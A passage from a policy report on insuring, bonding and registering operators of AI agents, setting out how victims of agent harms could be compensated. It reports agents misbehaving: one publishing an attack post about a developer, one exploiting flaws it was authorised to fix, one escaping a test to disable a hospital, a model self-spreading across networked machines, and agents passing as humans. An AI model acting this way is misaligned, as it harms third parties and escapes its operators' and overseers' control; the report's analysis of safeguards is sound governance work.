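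A lower premium for careful operators works better. The check saves the insurer $500 on average, so an insurer that can verify that an operator does it could offer, for example, a $400 discount. Insurer and operator would then each be $100 better off. The insurer can also raise the premium after a claim, and an operator can't avoid the increase by taking a new pseudonym, because the insurer knows who they are.

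Ordinary liability policies do not cover harm that the policyholder intended. This exclusion would be especially problematic for victims of AI agents because, like Shambaugh, they often cannot tell whether the operator ordered the act.

The British motor insurance system compensates victims even when the driver meant to harm them. In *Hardy v Motor Insurers' Bureau* (1964), the Court of Appeal held that the bureau, an industry body that pays victims of uninsured drivers, had to compensate a security officer whom a driver had deliberately injured. In 2017 the government and the bureau removed an exclusion for terrorism, which leaves insurers to meet those claims, according to the law firm Keoghs.

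An agent scheme could copy this rule by making the insurer pay the victim and then seek repayment from the malicious operator, whose name it already has. For deliberate harm, the insurer would in effect be a surety. Other policyholders would bear any losses it could not recover.

### Policies on sale in late 2026

Several insurers sell policies for AI agents, almost all to companies. Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* describes one that covers agents' wrong decisions and claims over what an AI system writes, including defamation. Lloyd's underwriters back it, and brokers sell it in the United States and Canada. CSIS lists others from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), Munich Re and AXA XL. Coverager's *HSB introduces AI liability insurance for small businesses* describes a policy for smaller firms.

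| Seller | Buyers | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Armilla | Companies that build or use AI | Up to $25 million per company and $5 million per model, after a technical review of each system |
| AIUC | Companies that build or use AI agents | Up to $50 million per company |
| Munich Re | Companies with a measurable AI system | Pays if performance falls below an agreed target |
| AXA XL | Companies developing or deploying their own generative models | Excludes users of outside services such as ChatGPT |
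| HSB | Small and medium-sized businesses | Partner insurers add it to their own policies, once regulators approve |

AIUC ties its insurance to a certificate called AIUC-1. The voice-software company ElevenLabs, the first to insure voice agents this way, reports that its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. According to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls, with an annual audit and quarterly technical retests.

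Zeltser also points out that AIUC writes the framework, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. He compares this to the credit-rating agencies that took fees from the companies they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that lax testing would cost them money because they would have to pay for the losses. The strength of that incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears itself. The framework also doesn't define "AI agent", so a company decides which of its agents to certify. A platform should check that the certificate covers the agent and model in use.

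Someone who runs OpenClaw at home would struggle to buy any of these policies. There may be many such people, since Li reports in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that the software had more than 260,000 stars, or user bookmarks, on GitHub by March 2026. A standard US homeowner's policy offers limited help because it covers defamation only if the owner buys an addition. A platform that required insurance today would therefore exclude most hobbyists, however careful they were.

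### Exclusions from ordinary policies

A company's general liability policy may not cover its AI agents. Many older policies do not mention AI and so may cover it by default, but in January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wordings for US insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. One of them, *Exclusion* (Insurance Services Office, 2025), removes cover for "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel, when it arises out of generative AI. Lyons (2026) notes in *Arising Out of AI?* that the definition of generative AI includes any trained system that can create text, images, audio, video or code. That would apply to practically every agent built on a language model.

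The insurer W.R. Berkley has gone further in its policies for directors' liability and professional mistakes. CSIS reports that its exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an unproven allegation could be enough to remove cover.

More than 60 insurers applied to US state regulators in 2026 to exclude AI from their policies, and regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. Insurers do not necessarily use the exclusions once they are approved. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to apply its own. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported in July that even an executive who helped write the standard wordings did not know how many insurers had adopted them.

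Cyber insurers have mostly clarified their policies instead of excluding AI, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). But these policies usually pay only after a security event, such as unauthorised access. Suppose a company gives an agent access to its network to fix security flaws, and the agent exploits one and exposes customers' data. The policy may not pay, because there was no outside attacker and the agent's access was authorised at the start. The Insurance Services Office confirmed in July that it was also drafting exclusions specifically for agents.

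Even where cover exists, insurers may argue over whose policy should pay. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, in Insurance Business, describes how a business may blame the developer of its agent, and the developer may reply that the business set it up wrongly. A platform should therefore accept only insurance certificates that expressly cover agents, and require the operator's insurer to pay the victim first and settle with other insurers afterwards.

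### One fault, thousands of claims

The $400 premium assumes that claims are independent. If they are, the insurer with 1,000 policyholders has about a 7% chance of nine or more claims in a year, which would cost more than that year's premiums. But if 100 of those operators use the same model and an update causes each of them a $50,000 claim, the insurer owes $5 million, or more than 12 years of premiums.

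Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers cannot afford a mistake by one AI provider that causes 1,000 or 10,000 losses. Reinsurance, which insurers buy to cover their own largest losses, does not fully solve this problem, because operators in every country may depend on the same few models.

An insurer can cap what it pays for one event, but victims then bear any losses above the cap. With a cap of $1 million, the 100 victims in the example would receive $10,000 each, a fifth of their losses. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests other sources of money for catastrophes, including a mutual fund owned by the leading model developers and government backstops. The US government has provided backstops for nuclear accidents since 1957 and for terrorism losses since 2002. A backstop keeps insurance available but moves part of the cost of unsafe agents from operators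 to taxpayers.

### Whether insurers reduce accidents

Supporters of compulsory insurance often describe insurers as private regulators. American fire insurers founded the body that writes many building safety rules, and motor insurers have funded vehicle safety research since 1959. These examples show that insurers can promote safety, but not how many accidents this work prevented.

Better evidence comes from underground fuel tanks. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) found that costly leaks fell by more than 20% after Michigan closed a state fund that paid to clean up leaks, leaving tank owners to buy private insurance. The private insurers charged less for safer tanks, which gave owners a reason to replace old ones.

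The evidence from motor insurance is less encouraging. Cohen and Dehejia (2004) compared US states from 1970 to 1998 and found that insuring more drivers led to more traffic deaths, apparently because insured drivers took less care. Their method depends on the assumption that compulsory insurance laws affected deaths only by changing how many drivers were insured.

Cyber insurance is the closest comparison to insurance for agents. CSIS cites a 2025 study by Schwarcz and Wolff, which concluded that cyber insurance had largely failed to improve security. Insurers competed on price, asked shallow questions and seldom verified the answers. They may also have helped finance more attacks by reimbursing ransoms.

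These results suggest that insurance reduces harm when insurers can observe precautions and adjust the price. Agents keep logs, so insurers could at least do this. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu (2026) tested controls based on the logs of 1,000 coding tasks and found that they cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. The test did not involve insurance claims, so it does not show that an insurer would achieve the same reduction.

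Close monitoring by an insurer would weaken the operator's privacy. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes a start-up, Harbor, that wants to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad decisions and insure the remaining risk. Such an insurer could hold both the operator's name and a record of everything their agents did. An independent auditor could prevent this by checking the logs under the agent's pseudonym and sending the insurer only the results.

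### Proposals to make insurance compulsory

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has called on governments to make AI companies carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. He expects insurers' scrutiny to push developers to make AI safer. CSIS objects that the United States has only about a hundred commercial reactors, all at known sites under one regulator, whereas tens of thousands of organisations deploy AI in millions of places. The objection is even stronger for agents that run on home computers. LawAI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* proposes requiring insurance only for certain uses of AI, and imposing strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, for some harms.

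The two parts of that proposal depend on each other, because liability insurance pays only what the policyholder legally owes. Weiss, in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, records that Shambaugh told an actuaries' magazine he did not consider the post about him libellous. If he is right, a fully insured operator's policy would have paid him nothing. He added that insurers would struggle to price such risks until the law settled who was responsible.

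Businesses can also require insurance by contract. Armilla's *Your AI product passed technical due diligence* claims that large American companies now require AI cover as a condition of purchase. Armilla profits from that demand, so its claim is weak evidence of how common the practice is.

Few insurers will sell the cover, which is the most immediate argument against requiring it by law. If nobody will insure an activity, making insurance compulsory bans it. American states faced this problem with high-risk drivers and made insurers share them through special pools. A similar pool for agents would keep the market open, but careful operators would probably pay part of the cost.

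Requiring insurance would also give insurers much power over who may run an agent. Insurers are not elected, and they have little reason to consider the public value of, say, a free translation service for dissidents. Small operators would suffer most, since a $400 premium is more than twice what Kudzu's creator had spent on computing. Exempting agents that cannot publish widely or handle money would spare many hobbyists without leaving the largest risks uninsured.

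Compulsory insurance would be harder to enforce for AI agents than for cars. Massachusetts made motor insurance compulsory in 1927, and every other US state except New Hampshire followed. About one US driver in seven still has no insurance, even though the police can stop a car and ask for proof. An unregistered agent has no equivalent of a number plate, so some victims will never find an insurer to claim against.

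### Paying victims of untraced operators

Britain has a fund for the equivalent problem with drivers. According to MIB's *Modernising the Untraced Drivers Agreement* (2017), the Motor Insurers' Bureau began covering victims of uninsured drivers in 1946 and has had a formal agreement covering hit-and-run victims since 1969. Harper Macleod's *Making claims against untraced or uninsured drivers* explains that every company selling compulsory motor insurance must join the bureau and contribute. Insured drivers therefore ultimately pay for the fund through their premiums.

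Under the *Untraced Drivers Agreement* (2017), MIB investigates each claim at its own cost. If it finds that the missing driver would more likely than not have been liable, it pays what a court would have awarded. Victims must cooperate with the police if asked, and cannot claim for losses that another insurer would cover. Figures for the total paid to victims of untraced drivers are hard to find.

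The bureau pays for property damage by an unidentified vehicle only if it has also paid someone for a significant injury in the same accident. A significant injury is one that leads to death, at least two nights in hospital or at least three outpatient sessions. The bureau deducts £400 from each property claim and caps the total for each accident. The injury condition probably exists to prevent fraud, since people could damage their own cars and blame an untraceable driver.

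A fund for victims of untraced agents could not copy that condition, because agents mostly cause financial losses rather than physical injuries. It could instead require a record of what the agent did from an independent service, such as a bank or code-hosting site. It could also cover victims of straw operators. MIB already treats a driver who gave false details as untraced, so the lie does not prevent the victim from being compensated.

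If 100,000 insured operators each paid a $20 levy, the fund would have $2 million a year, enough for 40 claims of $50,000. The levy would add 5% to a $400 premium. Honest operators would resent paying for people who evade the rules, but the cost would give their insurers a reason to help platforms find uninsured agents. British motor insurers have the same incentive, and their bureau runs the database that police use to identify uninsured cars.

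## Assembling the safeguards for a given kind of agent

The designer should start from the harm a particular agent could do, and ask whether anyone can cap the loss, prove it and compensate for it with money. Making every operator register, post a bond, leave a name with a third party and buy insurance would be more than most agents need, and few hobbyists would pay for all of it.

| Question | If yes | If no |
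|---|---|---|
| Can someone other than the operator cap the loss? | A bond as large as the cap can cover it | Restrict what the agent can reach, and insure part of the loss |
| Can records outside the operator's control prove it? | A program or verifier can order payment | A person has to judge the claim |
| Would money put it right? | The victim may never need the operator's name | A third party should hold the name |

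The answer to all three questions is usually yes for a shopping agent with a daily spending limit, but all three may be no for an attack on someone's reputation.

### Werbach's tiers and the algorithmic corporation

In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach (2026) proposes a three-tier register of agents modelled on company law. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier that makes it visible to the legal system. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) explain that standard registration adds a record of what the agent is for, who is responsible for deploying it, which data it may use and how autonomous it is, and that the deployer gets legal protections in return. Full registration also requires a surety bond, posted through a smart contract, and a Ricardian contract for resolving disputes, which both people and software can read. Werbach expects the register to give insurers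 the information they need to sell cover, and thinks the system can then sustain itself without a government mandate.

Arbel and colleagues start from ownership instead. In their proposal, humans own an algorithmic corporation and AI agents run it. The government issues the corporation a secret key, and the agent that holds the key can give other agents narrower permissions, such as authority to buy up to $100 of supplies. The law treats anything an agent does with those permissions as the corporation's own act, so the corporation cannot escape a claim by arguing that a sub-agent exceeded its instructions.

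The owners must disclose who they are when they form the corporation, and a change of ownership takes effect only once it is on the public record. But an agent's credential does not have to show the owner's name to the businesses it deals with. Arbel and colleagues compare this to a card payment, in which the shop checks the card and only the bank knows whose it is. The comparison holds only if casual searchers cannot open the ownership record, so an operator who fears harassment would need a legislature to restrict access to it.

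Blycha and colleagues propose a register closed in this way. Anyone can search it by agent but not by name, and the registrar discloses who is responsible only as local law provides. Companies linked to the team have applied for patents on the design.

| Model | What the public can learn | What the registry knows | What a court can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Werbach's tiers | The agent's identifier and, from the middle tier, its deployer if the record is open | The deployer, from the middle tier | The deployer and, at the top tier, the terms of the bond and dispute contract |
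| Algorithmic corporation | The corporation's number, and its owners if the record is open | The owners, the keys and the limits on each key | The owners, and a signed trail from the act to the corporation |
| Blycha and colleagues' register | The agent's record, without a name | The name | The name, where local law allows |

### Objections to both models

Arbel and colleagues doubt that a voluntary register like Werbach's would be enough. Customers can insist on a registered agent, but a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle had no such choice, and neither did Shambaugh with MJ Rathbun. Some businesses would also rather not ask whom they are dealing with. Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law to require agents to carry credentials and businesses to check them. A business that failed to check might share liability for harm the agent caused.

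Blycha and colleagues object that Werbach's bond and dispute process deal with a breach only after it has happened. Their own software would compare each action with the operator's written instructions and block any action that fell outside them. They are testing this in a simulation that has not yet produced results. Desai and Riedl (2026) similarly argue that ordinary software engineering can restrain an AI agent, arguably more strongly than the law restrains a human agent. These arguments are a good reason to block destructive acts in advance, but blocking does not help the victim of an act that the software lets through.

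Both models attract operators by limiting their liability, at victims' expense. Suppose an agent causes $50,000 of harm, and its operator has posted a $10,000 bond and has $30,000 in savings. Under limited liability, the victim normally collects $10,000 without tracing anyone. If the operator had never registered, a victim who traced them could collect $30,000. Ignoring legal costs, the victim does better on average under registration only if the chance of tracing an unregistered operator is below one in three, as it probably is for someone running OpenClaw at home.

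Hadfield and colleagues warn that people could use legal personhood for agents to avoid liability, and note that existing law may hold people accountable without giving agents that status. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can already hold owners personally liable if they underfund a company, mix its money with their own, use it for fraud or order the wrongful act. But this requires a lawsuit, which a $2,000 claim rarely justifies, so a minimum deposit would protect small claimants better.

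On 29 May 2026, Argentina's government sent Congress a bill that includes only part of this idea. It would create companies run entirely by AI agents. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that corporate personhood would hand AI a master key to financial and political systems. In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), Arbel and colleagues answer that agents are entering those systems anyway, and that registration would at least make them visible. They concede that the bill omits the registry, the keys and the disclosure of owners. The bill would make each company liable for harm caused by its agents but give victims no way to find out which company is responsible.

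Arbel and colleagues also expect the AI running a corporation to behave well in order to protect the corporation's money. Kolt is less confident that incentives designed for human agents will work on AI. This disagreement matters less for holding operators to account, because the owner loses money whether or not the AI responds to the threat of a loss.

### An agent that posts and submits code

Suppose GitHub sets the terms for agents that submit code, and an independent adjudicator decides disputed claims and requests to reveal operators' names. An outside registry checks each operator's identity and gives GitHub only a pseudonym. An agent that only submits code needs a $50 deposit.

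An agent that may also write about people needs a $1,000 deposit. Its operator promises, in terms like those suggested earlier, that the agent will publish nothing about a named person on any site unless the operator has first signed an approval and filed it with GitHub. The operator can still criticise anyone but has to take responsibility for the words beforehand. An operator who breaks the promise loses the whole deposit, with $500 going to the person named and $500 to a victims' fund, so that operators cannot recover everything by staging a claim.

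Under these terms, Shambaugh would have received $500 without having to prove defamation if GitHub had no approval on file. GitHub would have suspended all of the operator's agents, and the operator would have had to hand over the logs or lose by default. If GitHub had an approval, Shambaugh would have known that the operator authorised the attack. An operator who set up software to sign every approval would be in the same position as one who signed by hand.

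If an approval were on file, though, the $500 would not be due. Shambaugh did not consider the post libellous, so a right to reply on the agent's blog might have helped him more than a defamation claim.

The public would not learn the operator's name. The adjudicator could release it to Shambaugh's lawyer if the operator ignored an order that payment could not satisfy, such as an order to take the post down. A court could also order the registry to disclose the name.

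A hobbyist who borrows the deposit at 20% and earns 4% on it pays a net $160 a year for a $1,000 deposit, or $8 for a $50 deposit. If the identity check costs $10, the first-year total is $170 or $18. Many hobbyists would choose the cheaper permission, which would not allow their agents to write about anyone.

These safeguards don't cover reputational damage beyond $500 or copies of the post on other sites. The post about Shambaugh appeared on the agent's own blog, so he would also have needed something to tie the blog to the GitHub account, such as a signed link. An operator as careful to avoid notice as Rathbun's might have passed the agent off as a human contributor.

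### An agent that spends up to $500 a day

Suppose an agent buys supplies for its operator's customers with the customers' money, and the firm that issues its payment card sets the terms, including a daily spending limit. The issuer can enforce the limit because it sees every payment. Listing the limit in a public register, as Arbel and colleagues suggest for permissions in general, is not enough by itself. Two shops that each check a $400 purchase against the register would both accept it, even if the two purchases together exceed the limit.

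If customers have 14 days to complain, the most they can have at stake at once is 14 × $500, or $7,000. A bond of that size could repay them but would not deter the operator from stealing all $7,000. People usually notice when an order does not arrive, so suppose the chance of catching the theft is 90%. To deter the theft, the bond must then exceed $7,000 ÷ 0.9, or about $7,778. With an $8,000 bond, customers get back up to $7,000 and the other $1,000 goes to a victims' fund.

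A company that borrows at 6% and earns 4% on the deposit pays $160 a year. A hobbyist who borrows at 20% pays $1,280. A surety charges 1% to 3%, or $80 to $240, so it is a much better choice for a hobbyist who qualifies. Cutting the limit to $50 a day reduces all these costs by 90%.

The card issuer already knows the operator's name, since financial firms have to identify their customers. A surety would know it too, and a court could obtain it from either firm. Shops and buyers see only a pseudonym.

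The American Arbitration Association's *Identity, Trust, and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce* argues that a payment system for agents is incomplete without ways to establish identity, record agreements and settle disputes. The association sells dispute resolution, but its point is sound. ADRP, a draft protocol posted with the IETF (2026), would settle cryptographic disputes automatically and send disputes about meaning to arbitration. The card issuer could divide cases in a similar way. It can check its own records to see whether the agent paid an unlisted shop, but an arbitrator would have to decide whether the agent bought the printer the customer asked for.

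The bond pays nothing to customers who complain after day 14, and it does not cover the consequences of a failed purchase, such as a cancelled event. An operator with cards from ten issuers could also spend $5,000 a day, so issuers need to count each operator's cards in a shared registry and require a bond for each card.

The law on such purchases is unsettled too. A US Senate bill, S. 5051, would let people appoint agents to shop and manage accounts for them. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the bill does not specify when an agent can legally bind its user. A shop might therefore go unpaid and be unsure who owes it the money.

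### An agent that can break into computer systems

Security firms use such agents to find weaknesses before criminals do. Suppose a national cybersecurity agency licenses each operator, and one agent escapes its test and disables a hospital's computers, causing $20 million of losses. A $20 million bond would cost a company about $400,000 a year at a net 2%, which would close most small security firms.

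Insurance is cheaper but covers less. If an operator has a 0.1% chance each year of a claim that uses up a $5 million policy, the expected cost is $5,000 a year. With the same mark-up as the $400 premium worked out earlier, the policy would cost $8,000 a year. A real quote might be much higher, because one faulty model could cause many such claims at once. The hospital would receive $5 million and have to seek the other $15 million from the operator's assets or a government backstop, and no payment would make up for a patient's death.

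The licence should therefore focus on preventing the harm. The agent should be able to reach only systems whose owners have agreed to the test, and someone other than the operator should be able to stop it. Blycha and colleagues describe an NVIDIA system that uses separate hardware to isolate each agent and can quarantine one that tries to leave. The operator would pay for this containment and for audits on top of the premium.

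The agency and the model's supplier would know the operator's name from the start. The insurer would know it too, and the hospital should get it as soon as evidence ties the attack to the agent. Keeping the name from the public may still be justified, because criminals might retaliate against a named tester.

Naming a wealthy operator does not prevent an attack. Investigators eventually traced the agents that attacked Hugging Face to OpenAI. On 16 November 2026 California sued, alleging that OpenAI had developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

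Suppliers and governments have already restricted who can use the most capable models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model in April 2026. The model could find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in networks thought to be highly secure. The US Commerce Department later ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Nationality is a crude test for a licence, since it excludes honest foreign security teams and admits dishonest citizens.

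### Tests for a scheme in operation

The share of valid claims that a scheme pays is hard to measure, because the scheme decides which claims are valid. An outside reviewer should examine a random sample of refusals. Suppose a scheme pays 60 of 100 claims, and the reviewer finds that 5 of 20 sampled refusals were wrong. Then about 10 of the 40 refused claims were probably valid. If all the paid claims were valid, the scheme paid about 60 of 70 valid claims, or 86%. The reviewer should repeat the calculation in dollars, since a scheme could pay every small claim and few large ones.

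Time to payment should run from the victim's first report, not from the day the scheme accepts the claim as complete. The slowest tenth of cases matters as well as the median, because victims in those cases may have given up work or borrowed money while they waited.

A count of wrongful disclosures needs to include leaks as well as faulty rulings. Li describes a platform for agents that left a database key exposed in its web page. Anyone who found the key could obtain 35,000 email addresses, 1.5 million authentication tokens and agents' private messages. An adjudicator is unlikely to release that many names by mistake, so counting only faulty rulings would miss most of the danger.

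Whoever runs a scheme can measure the cost of returning under a new name by hiring people to get an account banned and then record what they spend to get another one working with the same privileges. That cost includes borrowing the money for a new deposit, but not the deposit itself, which an honest-looking operator gets back. An identity registry proposed in an IETF draft would raise the cost at its higher tiers by requiring a separate physical device for each identity. If the cheapest acceptable device cost $60, devices for 1,000 identities would cost $60,000. A service that accepted the draft's software-only tier would not get this protection.

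The honest operators a scheme keeps out are the hardest to count because many never apply. Counting abandoned applications gives only a minimum. A better method is to offer a subsidised bond to a random half of applicants. If many more of this group finish registering, and they cause no more claims than those offered the full bond, the full bond was excluding people unnecessarily. Publishing this result alongside the others matters because a scheme can improve its record on claims by turning away everyone except large companies.

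### Operators who never join

Someone who downloads a model and runs it on their own computer can ignore every registry, because they don't need a model supplier's permission or a rented server. Arbel and colleagues argue that the law can control agents through the resources they need, above all computing power, but the law can withhold little from a hobbyist who already owns the computer.

Unregistered agents still need other people's services to do most things. Platforms can refuse to let them post, payment firms can refuse to move their money, and hosting companies can ask who is renting a server. Blycha and colleagues report that some banks have begun to block other companies' agents from customer accounts because the banks cannot tell what the customer authorised. Each service that refuses unregistered agents gives operators more reason to register, though some offenders will move to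 services that do not check.

A platform can refuse an unregistered agent only if it can tell the agent from a person. Suppose a site has a million accounts, and unregistered agents run 10,000 of them. A detector that catches 90% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of the people would flag 9,000 agents and 9,900 people. Banning every flagged account would remove more people than agents. Asking the account holders to prove that they are not AI would be milder, but Hadfield and colleagues warn that this burdens people. The site could keep that burden small by asking only when an account tries to do something that can hurt others, such as submitting code.

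US proposals would do more to help platforms recognize registered agents than to help them detect unregistered ones. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the AI AGENT Act would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to identify standards for authenticating agents to platforms. An unregistered agent could still pose as a person despite such standards. S. 5051 would register the companies that provide agents, not the individuals who run them.

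Payment firms can stop an unregistered agent from opening an account or collecting the proceeds of a fraud. Hadfield and colleagues point out that strict rules may push agents towards cryptocurrencies, which have no built-in way to identify users or reverse payments. They suggest that developers train models to refuse to use cryptocurrency unless a human explicitly tells them to. That would not stop a determined operator, who can give the instruction or run an altered model. Arbel and colleagues cite a version of OpenAI's downloadable model from which volunteers had removed most of the safeguards. Payment rules also don't prevent an agent from publishing a defamatory post, because doing so takes almost no money.

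Checks by hosting companies fail against an agent that steals its computing power. In an Anthropic experiment cited by Blycha and colleagues, a downloadable model spread to all eight machines on a network in four of five trials. The researchers had made the machines trivial to break into, so the result does not show that the model could spread as easily across real networks. But an agent that did spread across real networks would have copies on strangers' machines, and possibly no operator able to stop them.

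Tracing an attack to a household does not always identify the right person either, because the subscriber named by the internet provider may be another victim whose agent was compromised. Li reports that by February 2026 reviewers had found 341 malicious add-ons in a marketplace for OpenClaw, and that these had compromised more than 9,000 installations.

When an unregistered agent publishes on a private blog, the victim can ask the blog's host to remove the page and ask a court to order the host or internet provider to identify the customer. If that fails, only a fund for victims of untraced operators could compensate them.
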